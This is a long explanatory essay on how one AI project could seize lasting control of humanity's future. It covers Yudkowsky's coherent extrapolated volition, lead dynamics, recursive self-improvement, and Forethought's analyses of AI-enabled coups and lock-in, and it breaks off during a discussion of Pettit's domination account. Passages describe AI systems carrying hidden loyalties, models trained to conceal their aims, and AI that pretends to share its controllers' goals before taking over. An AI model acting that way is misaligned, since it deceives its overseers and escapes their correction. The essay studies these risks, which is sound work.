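# Hijacking humanity's future: how one AI project could take control of the long run, and whether its design can prevent it

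## What the worry is and where it comes from

In discussions of advanced artificial intelligence, "hijacking the destiny of humankind" means that one group of people uses an AI system to take control of civilisation's long-run course without the right to decide it. The phrase comes from *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, in which the American AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) described what he would want the first superintelligent AI to do if he and his colleagues at the Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, built it. One of his aims was to avoid such a hijacking.

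Yudkowsky's reasoning starts from the position of the programmers. A very powerful AI would affect everyone, and its starting conditions would largely determine how. In practice, whoever builds it first will set those conditions. But skill at building AI doesn't give anyone the right to decide how other people will live. Yudkowsky called programmers "ordinary shmucks" who do not deserve a larger vote than anyone else. He thought professional ethics required them to do the job without exerting undue influence.

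Yudkowsky also saw that nobody can fully meet this duty. A programmer who builds an AI to refer the choice of humanity's future back to humanity has still chosen how the AI will consult people and what will count as an answer. He conceded that "the decision to hand decisions to humanity is still a decision." How much this concession weakens his argument is perhaps the hardest question in the subject.

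Yudkowsky thought the matter was important because the future could be very long. About six billion people were alive when he wrote, and he thought that trillions of people or far more might live after them, across many stars. He believed that some of the key decisions about that future rightly belong to people now living, as long as later generations can rethink them. A programmer's mistake could take those decisions away from people now living and leave later generations unable to revise the outcome.

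### The basic terms

A superintelligence is an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. It could, for example, outdo the best scientists at research and the best politicians at strategy. A chess program does not qualify, because it surpasses people at only one thing. A project is the company, state body or team that builds and controls a leading AI system. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is one example, and a government laboratory could be another.

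Yudkowsky used the term "initial dynamic" for the first procedure the AI runs, which may later replace itself. A constitutional convention works in a similar way. Delegates meet under a set of rules and write a constitution, which then governs in place of the convention. The constitution may look nothing like those rules, but somebody had to decide beforehand who the delegates would be.

A project can fill in the initial dynamic by direct specification, which means giving the AI a fixed list of values or outcomes to bring about: protect human life, say, and prevent pain. Yudkowsky had seen many such lists and mocked them as the "Four Great Moral Principles". Their inventors, he complained, never asked what would happen if they had got the principles wrong. He also thought that no short list could cover what people care about, and he put this objection in symbols. Write human wants as a sum,

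U(x) = U₁(x) + U₂(x) + … + U₂₄₅(x),

where x is a possible state of the world and each term stands for one human drive. (The number 245 is only illustrative.) A list of ten commandments gives the AI, at best, rough copies of the first ten terms. The other 235 then carry no weight in its decisions, and it will sacrifice any of them for a small gain in the ten. An AI with a term for safety and none for liberty would confine people to padded rooms if that kept them a little safer. Yudkowsky added that human psychology does not really run on utility functions, so that even this picture is kinder to the list than the facts are.

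The alternative is a procedural proposal, which gives the AI a way to find out what to do instead of naming the outcome. Wills can differ in the same way. One testator leaves her house to her eldest daughter, while another instructs her executor to give it to whichever of her children needs it most. The executor can take account of things the second testator never knew, but she has still decided that her children are the candidates and that need is the test. Yudkowsky's own proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, is procedural. As Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* summarises it, the AI would do what people now living would want if they knew and understood as much as it did, to the extent that most of them would agree.

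### How hijacking differs from other dangers

People often confuse hijacking with AI takeover, in which an AI seizes control while pursuing goals its makers did not intend. Takeover is an engineering failure, but a hijacking can happen even when the system does exactly what its makers want. The problem is that they had no right to decide humanity's future for everyone else. Research that makes an AI reliably obedient lowers the risk of takeover, but it does not by itself lower the risk of hijacking, because an obedient system serves whoever gives the orders. It may even make hijacking easier, since a ruler gains little from a system he cannot trust.

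Hijacking does not require bad intentions either. Yudkowsky's example was *With Folded Hands*, a science-fiction story in which robots protect people from death, pain and distress but place no value on anything else people love, such as liberty. He imagined a careless developer who somehow solved the technical problems of AI but gave too little thought to its purpose. The result might resemble the story, with everyone safe but the future still lost. This case is on the borderline between hijacking and takeover, because the developer got what he specified but perhaps not what he would have wanted on reflection. If a developer did want that world and imposed it, that would clearly be hijacking.

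Human extinction is a separate outcome, and in 2004 Yudkowsky thought careless work was much more likely to end in extinction than in hijacking. He suggested that an AI trained to make humans smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces, leaving no people to govern. He gave choosing a good purpose for an AI lower priority than building one that does not kill everybody, and he compared arguing about the purpose too early to planning a victory party before the revolution. The worry about hijacking therefore applies only to a project that has already succeeded at the hardest technical work, and a hijacking would leave its victims alive, possibly in comfort.

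A company with most of a market, or a party with a large majority, affects millions of people who never chose it, and some of the effects last for generations. But competitors, courts, elections and deaths in office all weaken this ordinary kind of power, and later holders can reverse much of what earlier ones did. Hijacking would put a single holder beyond these checks for a very long time. The boundary is not sharp, since a dominant company might be on its way to that kind of control.

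Merely influencing the future is even more common, and it isn't hijacking. Yudkowsky remarked that a bird singing outside the programmers' window might change humanity's fate, because small causes can have large effects.

The worry concerns cases with three features: a single actor is in control, the control extends over the long run, and the actor has no rightful claim to it. A case that lacks any of these is a different problem. If nearly everyone on Earth agreed after long debate to bind their descendants, the descendants might have a complaint, but not against one project. A junta that used AI to hold a country for ten years would commit a grave wrong, but it would not control the long run. The third feature is the hardest to define. An elected government that built a superintelligence would have some mandate from its own voters, none from foreigners, and at most a doubtful one from people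 not yet born.

### Earlier and later versions of the fear

The British writer C. S. Lewis described much of this worry before anyone had built an AI. In February 1943 he gave three lectures in Newcastle, which became the book *The Abolition of Man*. In the last, he examined the phrase "man's conquest of nature". He argued that humanity's supposed power over nature is some people's power over others, because inventions such as aeroplanes and radio belong to particular people, who may share or withhold them. Lewis also considered power between generations. Each generation shapes the next, and each resists what its predecessors tried to make of it. If one generation learned, through eugenics and scientific education, to make its descendants whatever it pleased, that resistance would end, and everyone born afterwards would live under its decisions. Only a small minority of that generation would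 make those decisions. Lewis called them the Conditioners and foresaw a few hundred of them ruling over billions.

His argument holds even if the Conditioners mean well and their subjects are happy. He thought teachers in earlier ages passed on a morality that applied to them too. The Conditioners, by contrast, would manufacture the conscience of later people without being bound by it, so any standard they cited in their own defence would be one they were deciding whether to instil. Similarly, if an AI project's system shaped what later generations valued, their contentment would be poor evidence that the project had chosen well.

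Lewis had in mind a whole generation backed by an all-powerful state, whereas Yudkowsky's version needs only one team and its machine. For safety, Lewis relied on traditional morality, which he thought could develop, but only through people who already accepted it as binding. Yudkowsky expected later generations to condemn some practices that now seem harmless, as people now condemn slavery, and he did not want an AI to preserve the morality of any one period. He wanted the builders to design an AI that could find and correct their errors, and to give their own opinions no special weight in it.

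The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the problem to a wider readership in *Superintelligence* (2014). In chapter 13 he asked how anyone should choose a goal for a superintelligence while unsure which goal is right, and he examined Yudkowsky's answer at length. He credited it with limiting how much a small group of programmers can impose on everyone else, and so giving rival groups less reason to race to be first. He also observed that the proposal has free parameters, such as whose wishes count, and that different settings produce different versions of it. This supports Yudkowsky's concession, because somebody has to choose the settings.

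For most of this history, the people who worried about hijacking were writers and academics, and superintelligence was not yet in prospect. By 2026 the heads of the largest AI companies were voicing a similar worry in public. In September of that year, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, published a long post on the pace of AI development, a few days after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for the industry to slow down. *Sam Altman identifies two biggest risks facing AI's future* (Revell, 2026, Fox Business) reported that Altman had named two dangers, loss of control over AI and too much concentration of power. According to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, Altman warned of one person or company using an extraordinarily powerful AI "to impress their worldview onto everyone else", with results that he said could be "extremely dystopian".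 He wrote that avoiding both dangers means following a narrow middle path on which no single country or laboratory accumulates outsized power.

Altman returned to the theme on 23 September before the United Nations Security Council, where Amodei also spoke. According to Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*, Altman added countries to the list of those who should not be able to impose their worldview through the most powerful models. Before September, in *Our principles*, Altman (2026) had contrasted a future in which a few companies control superintelligence with one in which power stays spread among people.

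These statements show that Altman, the head of a leading AI project, regards control by one person or company as a separate danger from a machine that nobody controls, which is the same distinction as that between hijacking and AI takeover. They do not show that a hijacking is likely, and he offered no estimate. His position is awkward because OpenAI is among the few organisations that could take such control. TechRadar's *'We can't get it back'*, which reported a podcast interview where he drew the distinction again, noted that he is one of the few people who hold so much power.

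In the same interview, Altman said the world is better off with several AI efforts competing and taking slightly different approaches. Competition is meant to keep any one project from gaining control, whereas Yudkowsky asked what a project should build if it gains control anyway. Competition also suits a company that is one of several strong competitors. That isn't an argument against it, but it is a reason to look for support from people with less at stake.

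Whether the worry deserves this attention depends first on whether a single project could gain control of the long run and keep it. If it could, the next question is how wrongful control differs from the influence that inventors, founders and parents have always had on those who come after them. If such control is wrongful, the remaining question is whether a project avoids the wrong by building an AI that follows a procedure and leaves the outcome open, even though the project chose the procedure.

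## How one project could gain lasting control

For one project to control the long run, four things would have to happen in turn. The project would have to get ahead of its rivals, and its AI would have to speed up its research enough to widen the lead. The people in charge would then have to turn that lead into power over other projects, armies and governments, and make that power last. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, looked at similar chains of events and warned that evidence for one step does not automatically support the rest. The whole chain is also less likely than any one step. If each step had an even chance of following from the last, the chain would have about a 6% chance of being completed. At 80% a step, it would have a 41% chance. These numbers are only illustrations, since nobody has measured the real ones.

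A project could first gain what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, a lead in technology and other resources large enough to overcome all opposition. It could then use that advantage to form a singleton, his term for a world order with a single decision-maker at the top level, which could be a dictator, an elected world government or an AI. A hijacking would produce a singleton run by one project. An advantage and a singleton can each exist without the other. A project might hold a decisive strategic advantage and decline to use it, and states might form a singleton by treaty even if none of them could conquer the rest. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 and did not become a singleton, either because a small stock of bombs was not enough or because its leaders did not want to rule the world.

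### What a lead is worth

People usually measure a lead in AI by time. If a rival's best model today matches what the leader had three months ago, the lead is three months. How much that matters depends on how fast both are moving. Suppose that capability doubles every D months and that the follower is on the same curve, L months behind. After t months the leader has 2^(t/D) times the starting capability and the follower has 2^((t − L)/D), so the ratio between them is

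2^(L/D).

For a lead of three months, this gives:

| Time for capability to double | Leader's capability as a multiple of the follower's |
|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.19 |
| 6 months | 1.41 |
| 3 months | 2 |
| 1 month | 8 |

The follower in the bottom row is no later than the follower in the top row. Bostrom argued similarly in *Superintelligence* that if the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence takes days or weeks, one project will probably complete it alone, but if it takes years, several projects may go through it at the same time.

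Progress is already quick by this measure. Effective compute is the amount of computation that older methods would need to match a new model's performance. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) found that bigger training runs, better algorithms and improvements made after training were together raising it more than thirtyfold a year. At that rate it doubles about every two and a half months, so a three-month lead means having about 2.3 times as much. Yet leads of a few months have not let any company dominate the others. Doubling a model's effective compute makes the model somewhat better at its tasks, but that doesn't establish how much power it gives anyone over other people. The formula gives a ratio for whatever quantity we choose, and nobody has found a quantity that tracks power.

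The calculation also keeps L fixed while D shrinks. Faster research makes a lead more valuable only if whatever holds the followers back does not speed up too. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb four years after the United States did. If everything in those years had happened ten times as fast, the gap would have been less than five months, and the American advantage would have been no greater.

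Some of the checks on a leading project probably would not speed up as AI does. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI to produce a century of technological progress in under a decade, but they do not expect people to think, argue or pass laws ten times as fast. At ten times the speed, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. A rival, a regulator or a parliament would have as many months as before to respond to a leading project, but much more would happen in each month.

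Leads also shrink for ordinary reasons. Staff change employers, researchers publish, spies steal secrets, and followers can study the leader's products. Several followers might also pool their computers. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Forethought, 2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, notes that only three companies, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, had ever held the top score on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. So the field was narrow in April 2025, but first place had changed hands and no company had kept an early lead. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar expect the field to narrow further, because the cost of training a leading model keeps rising while serving one more customer costs little. Economists associate that pattern with natural monopolies.

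### AI that speeds up AI research

If the leading project's advantage stayed steady, several strong projects would still be competing. People fear a runaway lead because better AI could do more of the research that produces better AI. The British mathematician I. J. Good wrote in 1965 that an intelligence explosion would unquestionably follow once a machine could design better machines. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, showed that it might not, because new ideas may become harder to find as fast as the machines improve, or some other input may run short.

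Tom Cunningham, who works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, and his co-authors asked when progress would become self-sustaining. By this they meant that it would keep accelerating even if the number of human researchers and the amount of computing power stayed the same. In the version of their model that they compared with data, this happens when

(return to research) × (gain in research from better AI) × (gain in AI from better algorithms) > 1.

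The return to research is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues took both to be tripling each year, which makes the return about 1. They measured the gain in AI from better algorithms on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Their figure was 6.5, which means that doubling the efficiency of the algorithms adds about 4.5 points to the score. They had almost no evidence on the gain in research from better AI, so they worked out how large it would need to be. One divided by 6.5 is about 0.15, so each additional point on the index would have to make AI research about 15% more productive.

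They then roughly estimated how close the industry had come. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI gave engineers no clear benefit. Anthropic engineers who answered a survey for a 2026 model said that Claude now made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded (1.09^16 ≈ 4). On these figures, the product of the three quantities is a little under 0.6, which is too low for the loop to sustain itself.

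The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very probably overstated their gain. But the gain was rising, so an average over more than a year understates its recent level. They cite a comparison by Anthropic in which a model from April 2026 made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time, against 50% for models released in 2025. OpenAI reported that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. The return to research is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues list one estimate that puts algorithmic progress at tenfold a year instead of threefold. If only that figure changes, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the 9% estimate would pass it. But research effort has probably grown faster as well, which would raise the threshold again.

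Even a real acceleration could end early. If training a model requires two equally expensive processes and AI can improve only one of them, then making that one free only halves the total cost. Cunningham and colleagues call the resulting short acceleration a growth spurt. Shortages of data or of computing power for experiments could also stop an acceleration, and so could politics. Local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Cunningham and colleagues also think AI is more likely to accelerate in narrow skills whose results are easy to check, such as programming and mathematics. A project that wanted to overcome all opposition would need broader abilities, including diplomacy and manufacturing. Computer hacking would also be useful to it, and may accelerate too because it is close to programming.

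Other work makes a runaway look more plausible. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, added a loop through the economy, in which AI raises output and the extra output pays for more research. In their simple simulation, with software research fully automated and other sectors 5% automated, growth became infinite within six years. Real growth can't become infinite, but the result suggests that the loops can overcome diminishing returns under those assumptions. Cunningham and Parker Whitfill, in a research note for METR (2026), said they did not find the evidence for any of the possible bottlenecks overwhelming and could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration. In a 2025 forecasting study, the median expert gave a 20% chance that effective compute would be growing three times as fast by 2029, while experienced forecasters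 gave 8%.

On this evidence a runaway has not begun, though it could begin within a few years. It would not necessarily leave one project alone at the front, because a follower three months behind would reach the same threshold three months later unless something stopped it. The gap in capability could be huge during those months, and Cunningham and colleagues warn that small differences in technical skill could become large differences in power. The leader could also use the time to extend its lead. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, mentions three ways to do this: buying up chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors, and sabotage. Ordinary sales could also extend the lead, since a company with the best model earns more and can buy more computers. A government could create a lead of many years by merging its country's projects into one,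 and a commission of the US Congress has called for a Manhattan Project for AI.

### From a lead to power over others

A company with a very large lead would still have its computers in some country, where the police could cut off the electricity. To gain control of the long run, its leaders would have to work with the state, take it over or become too strong for it to stop. A head of state could instead take over the project. In both cases, a small group would need power that no small group has had before.

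Rulers have always needed soldiers to carry out their orders, officials to collect taxes, and workers to keep the economy going, and any of these people can refuse. When hardliners in Moscow attempted a coup against Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991, it collapsed within three days, partly because commanders would not storm the Russian parliament. Forethought argues that sufficiently advanced AI could remove this check. If machines can do the work of soldiers, officials and engineers, whoever commands the machines no longer needs to persuade people to cooperate. Strikes and civil disobedience would lose much of their force, and the ruler could replace even his closest allies.

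One risk factor in Forethought's analysis is an AI workforce that is openly loyal to the head of an institution. This can happen without anyone planning a coup. In one of its scenarios, an army facing a powerful rival hurries to replace soldiers with robots. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state but don't settle which comes first when they conflict, so the robots will follow some illegal orders. Forethought expects the law and public scrutiny to discourage such loyalty. But leaders have real authority and an interest in obedient systems, and it is hard to specify in advance what a machine should do in a constitutional crisis.

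A secret loyalty would be harder to resist because nobody would know about it. It is a hidden disposition in an AI to serve a person or group other than the people it is supposed to serve. In demonstrations, researchers have trained models to conceal their aims, but the deception was crude. At present, hiding a loyalty in a prominent system would take so much technical work that colleagues would probably notice. If AI systems did that work, there might be no people involved who could notice. AI systems that help build their successors could also pass the loyalty on to them. Outside auditors might miss it because their AI could be much weaker than the project's.

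The remaining risk factor is exclusive access to the most capable systems. Forethought points out that different groups could keep one another in check if everybody had these systems. But companies use their models internally for months before releasing them, and they have good reasons to withhold the most dangerous abilities. In April 2026 Anthropic held back its model Claude Mythos from general release because of its skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. It gave selected organisations access so that they could repair their defences. This cautious decision also left one company choosing who could use the model. Access could narrow further within a company. Researchers now need the best models to do their jobs, but if AI takes over those jobs, executives may be the only people left with access. Forethought estimates that by 2030 an AI company could afford to run millions or even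 billions of copies of a human-level system, if such systems used computation as efficiently as a brain does.

Each factor makes the others worse. For example, an openly loyal workforce could build secret loyalties into later systems, and a leader with exclusive access to the best AI could hide those loyalties from everyone else. Merging several projects into one would add to the danger, because nobody outside the merged project would be capable enough to check its work. But merging might also improve security and make a reckless race less likely, so Forethought does not rule it out in every case.

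Nearly all of this reasoning is about machines that do not yet exist. Replacing an army would take capable robots as well as capable software, and armies have their own reasons to be careful about what they buy. Forethought calls the risk "alarmingly high" without putting a number on it, but thinks precautions could make it very low. It finds that the danger depends mostly on how many people have access to the strongest systems and whether anyone can still refuse an order.

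A successful coup would give its leaders control of only one country. Forethought thinks that a coup in the country with the most advanced AI could eventually lead to control of the rest of the world, if rapid progress had made that country dominant. Other nuclear-armed states would be a serious obstacle, and expanding from one country to the world is perhaps the least certain step before making control permanent. If the coup leaders' AI only pretended to share their goals, they could hold power briefly before an AI takeover removed them.

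### How control could become permanent

Lock-in is a state in which some values or rulers persist for a very long time because nothing can displace them. No empire has achieved this so far, as all have fallen or changed beyond recognition. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023), by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, makes the most detailed case that lock-in could happen. It argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), defined as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, would make it feasible for an institution to pursue almost any goal for millions of years and perhaps trillions. The paper does not try to estimate how likely this is.

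They asked why governments have lost power in the past and whether the same causes would still operate. One cause is that the founders' intentions get lost. We cannot ask the people who wrote the Bible what they think about a new technology. An AI that had learned a founder's goals in great detail could answer such questions, and computers can copy it exactly. If each copy independently has a 1% chance of being corrupted by accident, the chance that a majority of three copies is corrupted is about 0.03%. Each additional pair of copies lowers the chance of a corrupted majority further. A single disaster could damage several copies at once, so the institution would keep them far apart.

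Rulers also die, and their successors often want something different. AI systems do not age, and medicine might stop human rulers from ageing too. It is unclear how much this would matter. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite the economist Bryan Caplan, who thought succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China. They also cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer without ageing. If Sandberg is right, most dictators lose power for reasons other than ageing.

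Some regimes fall to foreign enemies. Hitler spoke of a thousand-year Reich, but it ended after twelve years, when Germany lost the war. A singleton would have no foreign enemies. Other regimes fall to revolts at home, which often succeed because soldiers or guards join the rebels or stand aside, but AI guards with stable loyalties would do neither.

Lock-in could also result from an agreement. Treaties are fragile today because each government must trust the others to keep their word for decades. With AGI, governments could jointly design a system to carry out their compromise and give it the power to enforce the terms. Such a commitment could bind their successors as firmly as any dictator could. But a project that is already far ahead has much less reason to sign, and MacAskill and Moorhouse think agreements to share power may be possible only if people work on them before AI progress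 speeds up.

An institution would not need all of this at the start. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that a ruler might first secure his position for a few decades, then use that time to secure it for centuries. He could decide later which values to fix permanently, so there might never be a clear moment when the future became locked in.

The argument depends on two large assumptions. It begins with an institution that already has unchallenged military and economic power, so it gives no reason to think that any project will get that far. It also requires AI that reliably keeps to the goals its designers intended. Nobody yet knows how to build such AI, but Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think lock-in requires solving only an easier version of the problem, because human-level systems would be enough and a dominant institution with no competitors could use slow and expensive methods. They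 expect AI takeover to be more likely than a return to normal politics if people fail to solve even this easier problem and keep building stronger AI.

### How long it could last

A simple calculation shows how secure a ruler would need to be. Suppose that the chance of losing control is p every year, whatever happened in earlier years. The chance of still having control after T years is then

(1 − p)^T.

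A regime could look extremely secure by historical standards and still be far too fragile to control the long run. If p is 1%, a ruler has even odds of surviving 69 years, as long as the Soviet Union lasted, but only about a 0.004% chance of lasting 1,000 years. If p is one in a million, the chance of lasting a million years is about 37%.

A yearly risk of one in a million may be realistic. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate that natural disasters have about a 1 in 10,000 chance this century of killing everyone or permanently ending civilisation, which is close to one in a million a year. The worst asteroid strikes and volcanic eruptions do most of their damage by filling the sky with dust and killing crops. A civilisation of machines would not need crops, and it could run on nuclear or stored power until the sky cleared. The greater risks would come from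 other intelligent beings and from the regime's own mistakes.

The real risk would change over time. A regime that kept improving its defences might start with a yearly risk of 1% and halve it every fifty years. Its chance of never losing control would then be about 48%, whereas a constant 1% risk would almost certainly end its control within a thousand years. New technology or an unforeseen enemy could instead raise the risk. Uncertainty about p also matters. Someone who thinks there is only a one-in-ten chance that a ruler could ever reduce the risk to one in a million, and who otherwise expects 1%, should still put the chance of control lasting a million years at nearly 4%, almost all of it from the one-in-ten case.

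Holden Karnofsky, who had argued that this could be the most important century in history, named lock-in as one of the weakest parts of his case in a 2021 Cold Takes post, *Weak point in “most important century”*. He called his own treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" and acknowledged criticism from Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson's blog. *AGI and Lock-in* later answered part of this complaint by examining the main sources of change one by one.

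The most serious doubt is that an AI acting in the world has to keep learning, and learning might change its goals. Human values seem to be spread across many habits and intuitions rather than stored in one place that experience doesn't change. If AI is similar, perfect copying would not prevent this drift, because it would come from the system working properly. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman reply that an institution could keep unaltered copies of its original AI and run several of them whenever it faced an important decision. It could give each copy the evidence in a different order and compare their conclusions. If they still disagreed, the institution could choose something safe and avoid the question in future. In the extreme, it could forbid philosophy or stop all technological progress so that no new question arose.

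That reply is more convincing for some rulers than for others. A tyrant might accept a stagnant world, but someone who wanted an institution to keep learning what is good would have to let it think and accept some risk of drift. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman also concede that institutions that keep thinking about philosophy might all eventually reach similar conclusions, in which case only those that refused to think could lock in very different values. They consider their case for preserving information and defeating challengers solid, but are less certain of their case for stable goals.

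A revolt against a dominant institution would be much harder than any in history if the institution no longer needed human workers or soldiers. It could also have far more loyal AI systems than there are people, and could watch everyone if it had to. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suspect that it would need to do much less, mainly stopping anyone from building weapons that could threaten it or from leaving for regions it did not control. They are least sure about computer security, because centralised power might be vulnerable to an attack that a divided world would survive.

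Distance might end an institution's control even if rebels could not, because messages between stars take years and settlers in another galaxy could not consult Earth at all. Hanson describes a future in which colonists vary and compete as they spread, so that natural selection determines what survives. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman answer that each expedition could carry the same goals and a pre-agreed procedure for settling differences when two branches met. This works only if drift is already under control, so it adds little for anyone who doubts their answer on that point. An institution could also stay within a few neighbouring solar systems. The main remaining threat would then be alien civilisations, which might be as strong as it was. According to models that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman cite, it would probably not meet one for billions of years.

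They think there is at least a 20% chance that a society lasting a trillion years is feasible, and that it is more likely than not if aliens don't interfere. They think lasting millions of years on Earth would be easier, because a regime could let everything stagnate. These are careful judgements, but no experiment could test them soon.

The same methods could also protect institutions worth keeping. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest one that resists all change except through a few processes that people endorse, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. It could permanently prevent a dictatorship while still letting later generations decide how to live.

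## When influence over the future counts as hijacking

Even builders who want humanity to decide its own future must make some choices themselves, as Yudkowsky conceded. He thought that different reasonable definitions of a wish might lead to different final results. If any large effect on the future counted as hijacking, every builder would be a hijacker and the charge would be useless. The charge makes sense only if builders can and should avoid some kinds of influence.

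### Unavoidable and undue influence

Someone can have a large effect on the future without controlling it. Yudkowsky illustrated this with a joke about a random seed, the number that determines a program's later random choices. He imagined that the first superintelligence's seed might happen to decide who became ruler of Australia. He said he would roll thirteen six-sided dice to choose the seed, then auction the dice on eBay. The dice can land in about 13 billion ways, so the roll would select one of a huge number of possible futures. But nobody could use it to become ruler of Australia, because nobody would know which roll they needed.

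A builder has control over the future only if it would have gone differently had she wanted something different. We can measure this in bits, the units of information. Someone who can inspect n possible results and pick a favourite has

log₂ n

bits of control. Yudkowsky thought that if a project's first way of working out humanity's wishes failed, the programmers should have about three tries in all, or 1.6 bits. He said they should be extremely reluctant to go through sixteen, which would be four bits, and he called it gerrymandering to search for a solution that suited the programmers especially well. A team that settled forty yes-or-no questions about how everyone must live would have forty bits.

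This measure counts the alternatives without weighing their importance, so the choice of whether to allow slavery could count as only one bit. It also misses the influence of a builder who, without inspecting any results, chooses a procedure for the result she expects it to produce. The number of bits therefore can't settle how much influence is acceptable, and we also have to ask how builders justify their choices.

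### Yudkowsky's tests

Suppose a team of fifty people has built the leading AI and wants it to impose the team's constitution on the world forever. The constitution protects free speech, guarantees everyone an income and bans torture. The team spent years on it and believes that everyone will be better off.

The simplest test is whether the builders get a larger vote than anyone else. If everyone on Earth had one vote, these fifty people would together hold about one in every 160 million votes, but under their plan they hold all of them. They could pass the test by putting the constitution to a world vote and accepting the result, even if they lost. The test therefore concerns how a rule comes into force, not what the rule contains. It is incomplete because whoever writes the ballot question can affect the answer without casting an extra vote.

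Some people might claim that fairness entitles them to more. Yudkowsky imagined a man called Dennis who thinks any arrangement is unfair unless he owns the world. Yudkowsky answered anyone who raised this objection on Dennis's behalf by asking for their own advice, but said he would delete their name before reading it. "Give the world to me" would then be useless advice. Even a completely selfish adviser would have to recommend a general policy, and a policy of giving the world to whoever demands it would probably give it to somebody else, so the adviser would do better to recommend ignoring such demands.

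The team fails this test if its real principle is "our team should decide". Without the name, that becomes "some team should decide", which few people would accept without knowing which team. The team could reply that its constitution names nobody and contains principles anyone might propose, such as free speech. But a principle can favor its author without naming them. A landowner can recommend strong property rights, and a philosopher can recommend rule by those who have studied ethics longest. Yudkowsky's correspondent Samantha Atkins made a similar suggestion, that the best vision for humanity might belong to a rare individual or group. He answered that programmers who wrote their own definitions of wisdom and kindness into a search for leaders would be taking over the world by proxy.

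Yudkowsky's reversal test catches more of these cases. Builders ask what advice they would give to people whose values they abhor, if those people were programming a superintelligence, and then follow that advice themselves. Writing less than three years after the attacks of September 2001, Yudkowsky used al-Qaeda as his example. He imagined brilliant, cautious al-Qaeda programmers, afraid of ruining a future in which Islam would spread across the stars, asking how to advise an atheistic American Jew who is writing a superintelligence. He would never obey the Qur'an, so they need other advice that could rescue someone from errors he doesn't know he is making. Their best argument is that he would want them to follow the same advice. Yudkowsky thought they would tell him to consult what the whole world would want on reflection, since they could not persuade him to consult only Muslims.

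The team of fifty would not want al-Qaeda to impose a permanent constitution, however carefully drafted, so by this test the team should not impose its own. The team's belief that its constitution is better makes no difference, because the al-Qaeda programmers believe the same of theirs. Yudkowsky applied the rule to rights he valued himself. He guessed that humanity would eventually want a Bill of Rights, but he refused to write one into the AI, and said that if he wrote down ten rights he would get at least three wrong. When another correspondent explained that libertarianism means not imposing your will on others, Yudkowsky told him to go one step further and not impose libertarianism on humankind.

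The reversal test works only on builders who doubt themselves or care what their opponents would accept. A fanatic could say that he advises everyone, including his enemies, to obey the true religion, and that their refusal proves nothing. The test also doesn't lead to a single answer, since each side would also gladly advise the other not to build the AI at all. So the test gives the team a reason not to impose its constitution, but it doesn't establish which procedure, if any, the team should use instead.

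### What makes hijacking wrong

People who agree that the team should not impose its constitution may still disagree about why.

On an outcomes account, hijacking is wrong only if it makes the future worse, and a team with good values may rule well. Someone who cares only about outcomes could still support a strict rule against seizing power, because most people who have seized it thought their values were good. As the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) notes in *Being nicer than Clippy*, consequentialists, who judge actions by their results, often defend such rules even where breaking them seems likely to do more good. But on their view the rule is a precaution, so a hijacker who really did make the future better would have wronged nobody.

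On a fairness account, hijackers take more than their share of a decision that belongs to everyone. To work out what is fair, the American philosopher John Rawls imagined in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that people choose the basic rules of their society behind a "veil of ignorance", where they do not know their own class, talents, religion or idea of a good life. Yudkowsky deletes only the adviser's name, but the veil also hides the facts that would let advisers favour themselves by description. For example, a landowner who doesn't know that she owns land can't favour herself by favouring landowners. Rawls thought that people behind the veil would first secure equal basic liberties, including political ones, and if so, they would not hand all political power to fifty strangers.

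Rawls designed this method for a single society, but later philosophers such as Charles Beitz extended it to the whole world. It also doesn't guarantee everyone a vote. The economist John Harsanyi used a similar method and concluded that someone with an equal chance of being anybody would choose the arrangement with the highest average welfare. By that reasoning, they would choose a dictatorship if it provided the highest average welfare.

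On a domination account, hijacking the future is wrong because it leaves everyone subject to power they cannot check. The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit has done most to develop this idea. *Freedom, AI and God* (Luck, 2024) quotes his definition, on which one person dominates another to the extent that they can interfere "on an arbitrary basis" in the other's choices. Interference is arbitrary in Pettit's sense if the people subject to it have no control over it, whatever the motive. He compares the dominated person to a bridled horse whose rider lets it wander where it likes. The horse is not free, because the rider could pull the reins at any moment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, republicans from classical Rome to eighteenth-century America thought that free people have nobody standing over them, not "even a benevolent and protective despot".

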